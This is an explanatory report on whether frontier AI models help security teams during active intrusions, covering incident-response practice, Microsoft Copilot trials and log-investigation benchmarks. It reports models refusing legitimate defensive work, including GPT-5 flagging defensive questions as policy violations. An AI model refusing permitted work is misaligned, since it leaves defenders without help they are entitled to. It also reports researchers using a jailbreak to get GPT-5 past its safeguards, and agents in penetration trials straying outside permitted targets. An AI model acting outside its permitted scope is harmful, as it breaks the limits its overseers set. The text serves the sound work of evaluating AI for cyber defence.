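# Can Frontier AI Models Help Defenders During an Active Cyber Incident?

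## What defenders do during an intrusion and what counts as help

Incident response means detecting, investigating and containing a break-in to computer systems, and repairing the damage. Many organisations leave the first part to a security operations centre, a team that watches alerts from the organisation's machines and looks into the serious ones. In bad cases they call in specialists from a security company or a government agency. An incident is active while the attacker still has access, or while nobody yet knows how far the attacker got.

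Security teams can now also use general-purpose language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model can fail them in two ways. It may be unable to do the task, for instance because it misreads a log, or it may decline because the request resembles something an attacker would ask for.

The usual American reference for incident response is a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that writes technical standards. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), divides a response into three functions: Detect, Respond and Recover. Respond covers triage, investigation, containment and removing the attacker. In 2012, when the previous edition appeared, a response usually took a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and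 response techniques change so fast that the new edition leaves them out. For examples of step-by-step procedures, it refers readers to the *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote for federal agencies.

### One intrusion, from alert to repair

In an invented example, a clerk at a freight company types her password into a fake login page on Monday afternoon. At two the next morning, an attacker uses it to enter the company's network, finds a file server with an unpatched flaw and takes control of it. The attacker then creates a new administrator account and a scheduled task that contacts an outside machine every hour. Responders call these persistence mechanisms, changes that preserve an attacker's access after a restart or a clean-up. By four o'clock, the attacker has packed the customer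 contracts into files named 1.zip and 2.zip and copied them out of the network.

**Detection** depends on somebody noticing a trace of the intrusion. Monitoring software on the server flags an unfamiliar program that is sending a lot of data to the internet. The remote-access log shows a login from a country the clerk has never visited. Each is a single line among a great many harmless ones, so Nelson and colleagues want software to filter the events before people look. People still have to review what remains, which did not happen at a federal agency that CISA described in a September 2025 advisory. Attackers got in through a public-facing server on 11 July 2024. On 15 July the monitoring software raised an alert about one of their tools, but no one saw it. The attackers broke into a second server on 24 July, and the security team only noticed the intrusion when new alerts came from a database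 server on 31 July.

**Triage** means deciding whether an alert is a real attack and how urgent it is. The analyst on shift at the freight company first checks for harmless explanations, since the clerk may be travelling or an administrator may be moving files. CISA gives the example of an administrator whose remote software updates look like an intrusion. If she wrongly dismisses the alert, the attacker keeps working, but if she escalates every alert, the team spends the night on false alarms while the real case waits. Nelson and colleagues count this weighing of risk among the most critical decisions in incident response, and advise against handling incidents in the order they arrive.

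**Forensics** means reconstructing what the attacker did from logs, files and other traces. According to CISA, a responder has to answer questions such as how the attacker got in, which accounts the attacker controls, whether other machines are affected, and what data left and by what route. Our responder checks email and web logs for the fake login page, authentication logs for use of the password, the server's event log and task list for ways the attacker could get back in, and firewall logs for the copying of data. Each finding also gives her more to look for. Once she discovers the new administrator account, she has to check every other machine for it. Nelson and colleagues warn that skipping this step can let an incident "continue indefinitely on other targets" without the organisation's knowledge.

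Some evidence exists only in a machine's memory, and a hasty restart destroys it. Cyber agencies from five countries list this first among common mistakes in their joint advisory, *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2020).

**Containment** is action that stops the attacker going further, such as isolating a machine or disabling an account. Resetting the clerk's password at once would achieve little, since the attacker now has an administrator account, and it would reveal that the company has noticed the intrusion. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its partners list early password resets and early blocking of the attacker's addresses as mistakes, because the attacker switches to other credentials or another address and the defenders lose sight of the activity. An alarmed attacker may also set off ransomware,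 software that encrypts an organisation's files so that the attacker can demand payment.

But Nelson and colleagues point out that an attacker left in place for observation can take over more systems, and they leave each organisation to weigh that risk against the benefits of waiting. Mandiant (2026), Google's incident-response business, reports that attackers went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11, and attributes the rise largely to long-running espionage and North Korean IT workers. A spy who has been in the network for two weeks may do little extra harm in the hour it takes to map every foothold. But some criminal groups break in only to hand the access to another group. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to that hand-off fell from over 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, which is faster than any human team can respond. The freight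 company can't use these figures to decide whether to wait, because at four in the morning it doesn't know which sort of attacker it has.

**Remediation** means removing everything the attacker left, closing the way in and replacing stolen credentials. The company rebuilds the server from a clean backup, deletes the administrator account and the scheduled task, patches the flaw and changes the passwords. CISA wants responders to account for every way back in before they start, because the attacker could return through any they miss. Windows networks, for example, have a special account that signs the tickets users present to prove who they are. If the attacker may have reached the machine that manages logins, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises resetting that account's password twice. The system remembers two passwords, so an intruder may still have access after a single reset.

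Some delays come from access and approval procedures, and faster log analysis would not shorten them. In the federal case, the agency's response plan had no procedure for bringing in outsiders. CISA's responders at first had no remote access to the system that held the logs, and a change-control board had to approve their monitoring software before they could install it.

### Putting a language model to work

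The simplest arrangement is a chat assistant. The responder pastes in an alert or a strange command and asks what it means. The model has only what she pastes, and she takes any action herself. A model can also work as an agent with search tools, querying the logs and using each result to choose the next query until it has something to report. An organisation that trusts the agent further can let it change systems, for example by disabling accounts or disconnecting a server from the network.

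Automatic containment is older than language models, and Nelson and colleagues suggest considering it for tasks such as quarantining malware, as long as people can also choose the actions manually. The risk grows when an agent chooses among many actions. It might disconnect a server that the business can't run without, or alert the attacker before defenders have found the remaining footholds.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions, for both attack and defence exercises and changed only the tools. The defence exercise came from a public competition and had 31 scored questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection, with the logs in Splunk, a widely used log-search product. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points. The strongest models came close to their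 best score within about 20 tool calls per question. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheaper Chinese model, made over 100 and levelled off at a lower score. Doubling its budget raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, so more searching did not make up for choosing the wrong searches.

These scores probably overstate the models' ability. The competition dates from 2017, and some models could answer many of the questions without any tools, presumably from memory. For 23 of the 31 questions, the harness also supplied context from earlier questions. The models also had a list of questions to start from, which the responder at the freight company does not have.

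It also matters where a model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, under the provider's safeguards, meaning the training and filters by which the provider tries to prevent misuse. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Its training may still make it decline some requests, but no outside filter sits between it and the user. The case files can stay in the building as well, which is worth something when they describe unfixed flaws and stolen data. The drawbacks are the hardware and some loss of ability. The UK AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese models performed on cyber tasks like US models released four to seven months earlier, a result reported by Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*

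A refusal occurs when the model, or a filter around it, declines a request on safety grounds. Responders are likely to encounter refusals because they handle the attacker's own material. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security tells them to collect commands encoded in Base64, which can hide what a command does. Someone who pastes in such a command and asks for a plain version could be a responder or a criminal studying someone else's tool. Either might also ask whether a flaw gives control of a server, or which machines a stolen account can reach. The provider can read the request but often has no proof of who sent it.

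Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals on both sides of their experiment:

| Model | Refusals, attack exercises | Refusals, log investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 117 of 117 | 5 of 93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 106 of 117 | 0 of 93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 5 of 117 | 2 of 93 |

The counts are approximate, because the harness detected refusals partly by their typical phrases. Still, the safeguards on the two strictest models allowed nearly all of the log reading. Taking malware apart, or reproducing the break-in to see how it worked, is closer to the attack exercises, so responders doing that work should expect more refusals. Hosted models refused part of the work during a real break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and researchers have measured the causes of refusals in a live defence competition. As Mosk notes, Anthropic and OpenAI both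 offer less restricted versions of their models to security professionals they have vetted, an arrangement called verified access.

### What counts as help

A model gives meaningful help if the team reaches a better or faster outcome than it would have without the model. For the freight company, that means fewer stolen contracts, an attacker who is removed sooner, or one who doesn't come back next month. This is a stricter test than answering questions correctly. A good summary of an alert adds nothing if the analyst already understood it, and saving ten minutes on the logs doesn't help if the only manager who can order the server offline is asleep. Applying the test properly requires comparable teams facing the same intrusion with and without the model. Real attacks rarely allow that, so most of the evidence comes from exercises.

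Help during an attack also differs from help before one, and the evidence for help before an attack is better. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Mosk compared 13 of these firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from its models, over the six months before and after the launch. Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access increased the number of flaws they disclosed by about 120%, or some 36 more per firm each month, and vendors took no longer to fix the flaws reported to them. (Against 26 large non-Chinese firms, over a window that closed in May, the increase was about 40%.) The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, mainly because firms disclosed more flaws.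 The number exploited showed no clear change. This is good evidence that a model can help vendors find and fix flaws, but not that it can help during an intrusion, because the study has no data on how quickly anyone noticed, traced or ended a break-in. Nor could Mosk observe whether customers installed the fixes. The freight company hadn't, and it now needs someone to find the scheduled task.

Researchers who study the response itself mostly use five measures. The most common is the share of evidence found, scored against ground truth, the list of what really happened. This score usually doesn't reflect how much each item matters. A model that finds nine of ten traces gets 90%, even if the one it missed is a scheduled task that lets the attacker back in within the hour. Another measure, the number of false alarms, doesn't show how much harm each one does, which can be a wasted minute of an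 analyst's time or a payroll system taken offline unnecessarily. The number also depends on the mix of cases, so a model that calls everything an attack will raise few false alarms in a test made up mostly of real attacks.

Time is hard to measure fully because timing often stops when the model answers, before somebody has checked the answer. Kassianik and colleagues calculated the cost of each investigation from its model use and paid lookups, but left out the analyst's review. Completeness of repair, meaning whether the attacker still has any foothold and whether the way in is closed, is the measure closest to what the victim cares about. But a complete repair can still do damage by stopping a service for a day or wiping evidence that nobody had copied.

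Finally, a refusal count doesn't show which steps the model refused. Refusing a step the responder can do herself in a minute matters less than refusing one that has the whole team stuck. Refusals also distort the other measures when researchers score them as failures. Claude Fable 5 got 0% on the attack exercises because it refused every one before using any tools, so its score doesn't measure its ability.

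## Analysts with and without an AI assistant: Microsoft's Security Copilot studies

The most direct way to test whether an AI assistant helps defenders is to give it to some of them and not others. Microsoft began doing this in 2023 with Security Copilot, an assistant inside Defender XDR, the company's product for collecting and investigating security alerts. At the time, Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and could summarise an incident, explain what a script did and suggest how to respond.

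### Trials on two prepared attacks

*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes two trials. The first, in October 2023, had 149 novices, who were recruited on the freelance site Upwork, according to Microsoft slides (2024). The second, that winter, had 147 professionals who did security work for Microsoft and other large companies through a staffing agency. Three quarters of them had at least five years' experience.

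Participants logged into a Defender environment that held the traces of two invented attacks: an intruder spreading ransomware from machine to machine, and a fraudster who took over an employee's inbox, sent fraudulent emails from it and deleted the sent copies. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about the attacker's scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response, and wrote a short summary of what had happened. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had Copilot, and the control group used the same environment without it.

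The random split allows a causal claim because it makes the groups alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else, including things nobody measured. Any difference in their results then comes from the tool or from chance. If analysts chose for themselves whether to use the tool, those who did may be keener or better trained, and a comparison would mix up the tool's effect with theirs. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

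| Task | Novices: score | Novices: time | Professionals: score | Professionals: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining scripts | 34% higher | 22.0% less | 12% higher | 10.1% less* |
| Facts of the incident | 25% higher | 16.7% less | 1% lower* | 20.5% less |
| Choosing a response | 43% higher | 19.2% less* | 1% higher* | 26.3% more |
| Written summary (key facts) | 80% higher | 28.5% less* | 49% higher | 46.2% less |

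The table compares Copilot users with the control group. An asterisk marks a p-value above 0.05. Across the multiple-choice questions, Copilot raised the novices' accuracy by 35% and the professionals' by 7%. Overall, the novices were about 26% faster with Copilot and the professionals about 23% faster.

These speed figures are partly estimates. Copilot users tended to be more accurate, so Edelman and colleagues calculated how long the control group would have needed to match their accuracy. Novices without Copilot finished only five minutes later than those with it, partly because many gave up and guessed. Novices with Copilot thought it had saved them 38 minutes, and this gap is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask analysts how much time a tool saves.

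Professionals with Copilot were no more accurate at choosing a response, the task closest to an emergency, and they took longer. Edelman and colleagues blame the delay on Copilot's loading time, which was often over 20 seconds, on a task that the control group finished quickly. That is plausible, and faster software would fix the delay, but loading time doesn't explain why the professionals' answers were no better.

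Professionals gained the most on written summaries, but that result is also the least reliable. A language model scored each summary by counting how many of 15 key facts it contained. Professionals averaged 6.95 with Copilot and 4.67 without, but they could paste in Copilot's own summary, and the scoring didn't check for unsupported claims. A summary with seven correct facts and one invented stolen account would still have scored seven, though the invented account could waste an hour of somebody's time during an incident. *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, a 2026 field study of an AI assistant in a working security operations centre, describes an earlier experiment with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. In that experiment, summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong, while those that analysts wrote with a model's help took less effort and read better.

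The scores are also odd because novices sometimes did better than professionals. Without Copilot, novices included more key facts in their summaries (5.89) than professionals did. With Copilot, novices averaged 3.87 out of 5 on the response questions and professionals averaged 2.97. If both groups faced the same questions, as the description of the trials suggests, the test did not measure expertise very well. Perhaps the professionals made less effort, or the questions mostly rewarded reading what was on the screen. Edelman and colleagues point out that the professionals also had none of their usual tools.

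The researchers also concede that the tasks closely matched Copilot's features. Participants knew which script to examine and what to ask about it, whereas a responder in a real break-in must first work out which of thousands of scripts matters. Microsoft was also testing its own product, and it later advertised the results as "astounding" in an infographic, *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment*. Nobody has independently replicated the trials, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field.

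### Closing tickets in live operations

Copilot's effect on real work is harder to study because companies decide for themselves whether to buy it. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) compared 89 organisations that adopted Copilot with 88 that did not, using Defender's records of 95,522 incidents from March to August 2024. They matched each adopter to a non-adopter that looked about equally likely to buy Copilot, based on factors such as industry, country and number of Microsoft security licences.

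Bono and colleagues compared the proportional change at adopters with that at non-adopters, a method called difference-in-differences. This was meant to avoid crediting Copilot with anything else that changed that summer, such as an easier run of attacks. For example, if adopters went from 60 minutes per incident to 40 while non-adopters went from 60 to 54, adopters would need 67% of their old time and non-adopters 90%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 74%, so the method would attribute a reduction of about 26% to Copilot.

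In the first month after adoption, the adopters were 3% slower than this comparison predicted. They were 13% faster in the second month and 30% faster from the third month on. Only the last result was statistically significant, and only barely (p = 0.0487). The published standard error for that result implies a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 51%. Most alternative versions of the calculation gave similar estimates, though many of their p-values were slightly above 0.05. Bono and colleagues suggest that the delay occurred because organisations need time to learn the tool, but the data can't confirm this.

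The 30% reduction can be attributed to Copilot only if resolution times at adopters and non-adopters would have changed in the same proportion without it. Matching makes this assumption more plausible, but it can use only the data Microsoft has. Bono and colleagues give the example of a security team whose budget has just grown. The team may buy Copilot and hire more analysts in the same month, and Microsoft would see the faster work in its records but not the new hires. The organisations that expect to gain most are also the most likely to buy Copilot, so even if the 30% is correct for adopters, it would be too high for other organisations.

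A bigger problem for the present question is that the study measured only the time from when an analyst first opened an incident to when somebody marked it as resolved. This excludes the days an attacker may have spent in the network unnoticed. The study also didn't record whether the analyst reached the right conclusion, so quickly dismissing a real attack would improve the average time.

The main analysis also left out every incident that took more than 12 hours to resolve, because shift changes and new priorities affect long cases. This is reasonable in a productivity study, but it removes most emergencies. Any serious break-ins that remained would hardly have affected the result, because the method gives equal weight to a given percentage change in any incident. If one incident in a thousand were a serious break-in and Copilot doubled the time it took to resolve, the average would rise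 by less than 0.1%.

All these results are out of date. They come from tests of assistants from 2023 and 2024 that answered one request at a time, while current models can search the logs themselves and choose what to look at next.

### Trials with newer tools

Microsoft has since run a randomised trial of an AI agent that sorts suspicious emails, described in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). The trial gave 167 professional analysts 25 emails each, drawn from those that Microsoft employees had reported. A control group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the suspected attacks at the front of the queue. The other 59 got the emails in the same order without knowing that an agent had chosen it.

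The headline result, that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute, is partly a calculation. It assumes that the agent closes every email it labels harmless, as the product does, leaving analysts only the rest to read. It also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, as was the case with the 93 emails in the collection. If instead a fifth of the emails are attacks, the agent misses a fifth of those, and a fifth of its alarms are false, the figure falls to about 3 times. In both cases, over 80% of the gain came from analysts having fewer harmless emails to read.

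Bono also planted wrong verdicts. When the agent labelled a real attack harmless, analysts who saw the label missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. Bono takes this as a reason to close such emails automatically, since analysts mostly agree with the agent. But those analysts still caught the other 54% of these attacks, and automatic closing would catch none. Reviewing every email labelled harmless may not be worth analysts' time on an ordinary day. It looks more worthwhile when a company knows it has been breached and is looking for the email that let the attacker in.

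In July and August 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, tested an investigation tool from the company Dropzone AI (*SOC Analyst Fatigue*, 2025). It randomly assigned 148 people to work with or without the tool on two simulated alerts, the first about public access to a cloud storage folder and the second about failed logins to a Microsoft account system. Those with the tool were 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. They were also more accurate in judging whether the alert needed further action, at 97% compared with 68% on the first and 85% compared with 63% on the second. These differences are large, although random guessing would get about half of such judgements right.

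Researchers also scored how many of seven expected steps each person covered. From the first alert to the second, that score fell by 29% for people working manually and by 16% for those with the tool. The Alliance concludes that AI protects analysts from fatigue. But the tool may just as well have suited the second alert better, and two alerts are a short test of fatigue. Dropzone is a corporate member of the Alliance and supported the project, though the Alliance says the company had no influence on the content.

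Two other Microsoft trials tested routine administration, and neither involved an attack. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) found that Copilot made IT administrators about 35% more accurate and 30% faster. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), Bono, Cheng and Lozano randomly assigned 162 administrators to work with or without an agent for managing login rules. Those with the agent were 48% more accurate and 43% faster.

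*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts in a real security operations centre sent to GPT-4 over ten months. Nobody set the analysts tasks, so their queries suggest what they want from a model. They mostly used it to make sense of what they were looking at, most often by asking what a command did. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the answers led to better decisions.

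### The missing trial

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial in which comparable teams of responders faced the same live attack with and without a current model, although researchers have run such experiments for attackers.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied penetration testing, in which people break into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers paired 40 participants by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent. All 40 then spent eight hours on identical copies of one network. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Code running a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it seldom interrupted authorised work on safety grounds.

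Participants with the agent found more real weaknesses and reached more machines than those without it. They also went outside the permitted targets much more often, and a participant without AI got the highest individual score. When the agent worked alone for the same amount of time, it didn't get into any internal machines. Testing the model alone would therefore have missed most of what it could do when skilled people used it.

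The other recent trial found much smaller effects from AI. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study by the research organisation RAND, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 157 people to attempt attacks with or without models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The effects on completed attacks were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. The models refused requests from half of the participants who had AI, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups.

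Several of these experiments suggest that AI helps skilled people less. On RAND's easiest attack, novices gained 18 percentage points and technical participants gained 5, though the estimates are uncertain. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that at a hacking contest in November 2025, teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. Pogorelec mentions no random assignment, so the teams may have differed in other ways. Copilot's gains in accuracy were also smaller for more skilled participants. Companies call in highly skilled specialists after a serious break-in, so an average over participants of mixed skill probably overstates how much AI would help those specialists.

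A defensive trial could use most of Yu and colleagues' design. Organisers would pair teams of responders by experience and randomly choose one team in each pair to get a current model. Both teams would keep their usual tools. Each team would defend its own copy of a company network, with an attacker already inside, in a cyber range (a set of machines built for attack and defence exercises). The attacker would have to react to the defenders, since otherwise a team would lose nothing by revealing too early that it had noticed the intrusion. To keep the comparison fair, organisers could script those reactions in advance, or use human attackers who don't know which teams have the model.

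Judges would record when the attacker lost the last foothold, how much data had been stolen by then, and which services the defenders had shut down unnecessarily. They would also note each request the model refused and the step this blocked. A third group, using the same model with relaxed safeguards, would show how much of any disappointing result came from refusals rather than lack of ability.

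Such an experiment would be expensive, because twenty pairs of five-person teams would require 200 responders for a day or longer. If judges recorded only which team in each pair did better, the assisted teams would have to win at least 15 of the 20 pairs to bring the p-value below 0.05.

The results would also go out of date quickly. RAND's trial ended in January 2026. By that June, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues had given the same challenges to Claude Code with newer models, as they report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026). Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, including some that people using 2025 chatbots had almost never solved in eight hours. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, though they accept that this will cost far more. Most of the evidence on newer models comes from testing a model alone, probably because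 such tests take only hours and require no volunteers.

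## Finding an attack in the logs, with and without guiding questions

Researchers who test a model on its own usually give it the logs of a staged attack and score what it reports. In 2026, the best model on one such test earned over 90% of the points, while the best model on another found under 5% of the malicious events. The tests used different models, logs and scoring rules, so no single cause explains the whole gap. But the high-scoring test gave the model questions written by someone who had already worked out what there was to find.

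### Questions built from alerts

Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025), in *ExCyTIn-Bench*, staged eight attacks on Alpine Ski House, a fictional company that Microsoft uses to demonstrate its security products. Each attack copied a real one, such as a 2021 ransomware campaign. The model under test gets a database of 57 log tables, covering logins, emails, running programs and network traffic. It has up to 25 turns to query the tables and must work out what they contain.

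The questions come from the alerts that monitoring software raised during the attacks. Each alert lists the accounts, machines, files and network addresses involved, which the researchers call entities. They built a graph linking every alert to its entities, so that two alerts about the same account are connected through that account. They then picked pairs of alerts and had a language model write a question for each pair. The question describes one alert, and the answer is an entity linked to the other. This produced 7,542 questions, of which 589 make up the test.

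At the freight company, such a question might describe the alert about the file server sending data to the internet and ask which account had logged in from an unfamiliar country. The solution leads from the alert to the server, then to the login alert, and then to the clerk's account. About 70% of the test questions have a solution path of this length, and 22% have a longer one.

A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer can still earn 0.4 for including the last finding on the path before the answer and 0.16 for the finding before that, with each earlier finding worth 40% of the one after it. An agent that got both of these findings right but named the wrong account would earn 0.56. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 163 results they checked by hand. The judge also accepted answers that named two candidates if one was correct, because security experts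 said that a shortlist of two is already helpful. That is true if somebody checks both, but disabling both accounts would lock out an innocent colleague.

When the test came out in July 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest average score, 36.8%. That October, Microsoft (2025) reported 56.2% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, which makes the model work longer before it answers. SC Media reported that GPT-5 scored 37.5% at the low setting. A 2026 version of the study added GPT-5.1, which scored 58.2%, and Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 60.6%. All of these models now have successors.

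Wu and colleagues also varied which logs the model could search. They did this only with GPT-4o, an older model, but the result says a lot about guidance:

| Logs available to GPT-4o | Period of one attack | Full 44 days |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts and raw logs | 26.0% | 24.8% |
| Raw logs only | 21.3% | 18.4% |
| Alerts only | 45.9% | 38.2% |

GPT-4o scored highest when it was given only the alerts. This is partly because the test's answers come from the alerts, which recorded every step of each attack. Monitoring software in a real company may miss several steps, and some traces raise no alert, such as the changes on a server's disk that Alibaba's SecRespond tests for. Adding six weeks of other activity lowered the scores less than one might expect. The researchers say this is because many questions mention when something happened, which narrows down the part of the logs the model has to read.

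Two other results also show models scoring higher with help. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, scored 16.5% with basic instructions and 29.0% when the researchers advised it to use the alert tables as a reference. GPT-4o went from 35.4% to 56.3% when it could try each question up to three times, with retries based on its score. Responders don't get a score, so if the freight company's analyst blames the wrong account, she may not find out until the attacker comes back.

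### Training exercises for junior analysts

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana et al., 2026) tests 11 models on 25 exercises from websites that train security analysts. The evidence includes recorded network traffic, copies of a computer's memory, malicious files, phishing emails and server logs. Each model works as an agent on a Linux machine with forensic tools, can install more, and gets the exercises' 229 questions one at a time.

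| Model | Average share of questions answered correctly | Exercises fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.7% | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-5 | 80.7% | 5 of 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.0% | 4 of 25 |
| GPT-4o | 57.9% | 3 of 25 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 49.3% | 1 of 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.6% | 1 of 25 |
| o3-mini | 41.1% | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.5% | 1 of 25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23.3% | 0 of 25 |
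| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 0 of 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 0 of 25 |

Each exercise has about nine questions. A model with an 82% chance of answering each question correctly, independent of the others, would complete about 4 of the 25 exercises. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 8 because its errors were concentrated in some of the exercises. For both leading models, the most common cause of failure was an early mistake that made later answers wrong. For example, an agent that can't extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic can't answer questions about what the PDF does.

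Weaker models often failed to give any answer. Llama 3.1 8B ran out of turns on 63% of the questions, often because it kept repeating the same command, and GPT-4o gave up on 26%. The two leading models rarely gave up, so most of their failures were wrong answers (11% of questions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15% for GPT-5). During an incident, a wrong answer is more dangerous than no answer because the analyst may believe it and stop looking.

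The models did worst on evidence that needs decoding. On the one hard exercise with a copy of a computer's memory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 5 of 15 questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 4. Both models correctly answered about three quarters of the questions on how attackers hid their activity. They did better on questions about scanning, which leaves a regular pattern in network traffic.

The original exercise questions contained hints about the attack. For example, asking which address scanned the network implies that a scan took place. Jajodia and colleagues therefore rewrote many questions to ask first whether there was any evidence of such activity. In one exercise, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was originally asked for the web address of a PHP file, a kind of web script, that the attacker had visited. It searched the memory copy for ".php" and found the address. When it was instead asked whether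 the attacker had visited an address pointing to a file, with no file type named, it searched for programs and compressed archives, found nothing useful and gave up.

Rewording a question can also help. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini which machine had scanned the network, it compared traffic volumes and picked the wrong one. When they asked whether there had been a scan, it looked at connections to individual ports and identified the right machine. These are single examples, so they don't show which effect is more common.

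Even the reworded questions reveal which topics matter and in what order. The order also helps. When GPT-5 got all of an exercise's questions at once, its score fell from 88% to 75% on network traffic and from 76% to 62% on memory copies. Jajodia and colleagues defend guided questions as a fair test of junior analysts, who mostly follow instructions from senior ones, but they accept that expert investigation is more exploratory.

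They also gave four of the models 135 network alerts, 55 of them from real attacks, along with the recorded traffic. GPT-5 correctly dismissed all 80 false alarms but also dismissed 3 real attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 1 real attack but treated 7 false alarms as real. At that rate, a team would have to investigate nearly 90 of every 1,000 harmless alerts.

GPT-5 flagged defensive questions as policy violations, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, to make it complete every exercise. Its 80.7% score therefore measures its ability without refusals, and a responder using the model normally might have got less from it. Memory of published solutions seems a smaller problem. GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions on four exercises that appeared after its training data ended, though at least three of the four were easy.

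### Answers from memory

Memorization is a bigger problem in the 2017 competition, on which Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9%. Kassianik and colleagues repeated the questions without giving the models the logs or any tools. In one version the models got each question with the official answers to earlier ones, and in another they got only the question.

| Model | Question only | No tools, earlier answers supplied | With logs and tools |
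|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1% | 18.9% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 81.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 earned half of the points without seeing any logs. It earned three quarters when it was also given earlier answers, so those answers help a lot too. Claude Fable 5's result is stronger evidence of skill, because it scored 14.6% from the questions alone and 88.4% with the logs. However, seeing familiar log entries may have helped the model recall more. After each wrong answer, the competition also reveals a hint, deducts points and lets the agent try again.

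So current models can cheaply answer specific questions about a large set of logs. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $2.98 per 1,000 competition points, while DeepSeek v4 Flash, which made over seven times as many tool calls, cost $5.79.

Raising the spending limit helped Claude Opus 4.8 much less with the log investigation than with the attack exercises. Kassianik and colleagues compared its results at a limit of $2.10 per task with its results when the same runs were cut off at $0.80. The higher limit added 18.8 percentage points on the attack exercises and 2.6 on the log investigation. One reason may be that an agent attacking a server can see whether its attempt worked, but a log search that returns nothing may mean either that the attacker did nothing or that the agent looked in the wrong place.

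After OpenAI verified the researchers' account in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the attack exercises rose from 9.4% to 87.2%, as expected with fewer refusals. But its log score unexpectedly fell from 91.4% to 78.8%, and the other two GPT-5.6 models' log scores fell by similar amounts. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the change to verification alone, because OpenAI may have altered other things between the runs. A security team that gains such access would benefit from repeating its own tests.

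### Raw logs without questions

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gives the agent no guiding questions. The agent gets a database of Windows event logs and has to flag the exact times of the malicious events. Simbian, a company that sells AI agents to security teams, published the test in April 2026, and Kumar is its chief executive.

The researchers took 106 attack procedures from a public collection of recordings. Each procedure is a specific action by an attacker, such as extracting stored passwords. Because the recordings may have been in the models' training data, a simulator shifts the times and disguises the names before it assembles the logs into campaigns. A model therefore can't identify the attacker's account by recalling its name from the original recording, though it can still recognise the technique, as a good analyst would. The 26 campaigns in the published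 tests cover 105 of the procedures.

Each campaign has between 75,000 and 135,000 log records. The agent starts with a short threat briefing and can make 50 database queries, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*. The briefing gives it a little guidance, but the agent isn't told how many malicious events there are or when it has found them all.

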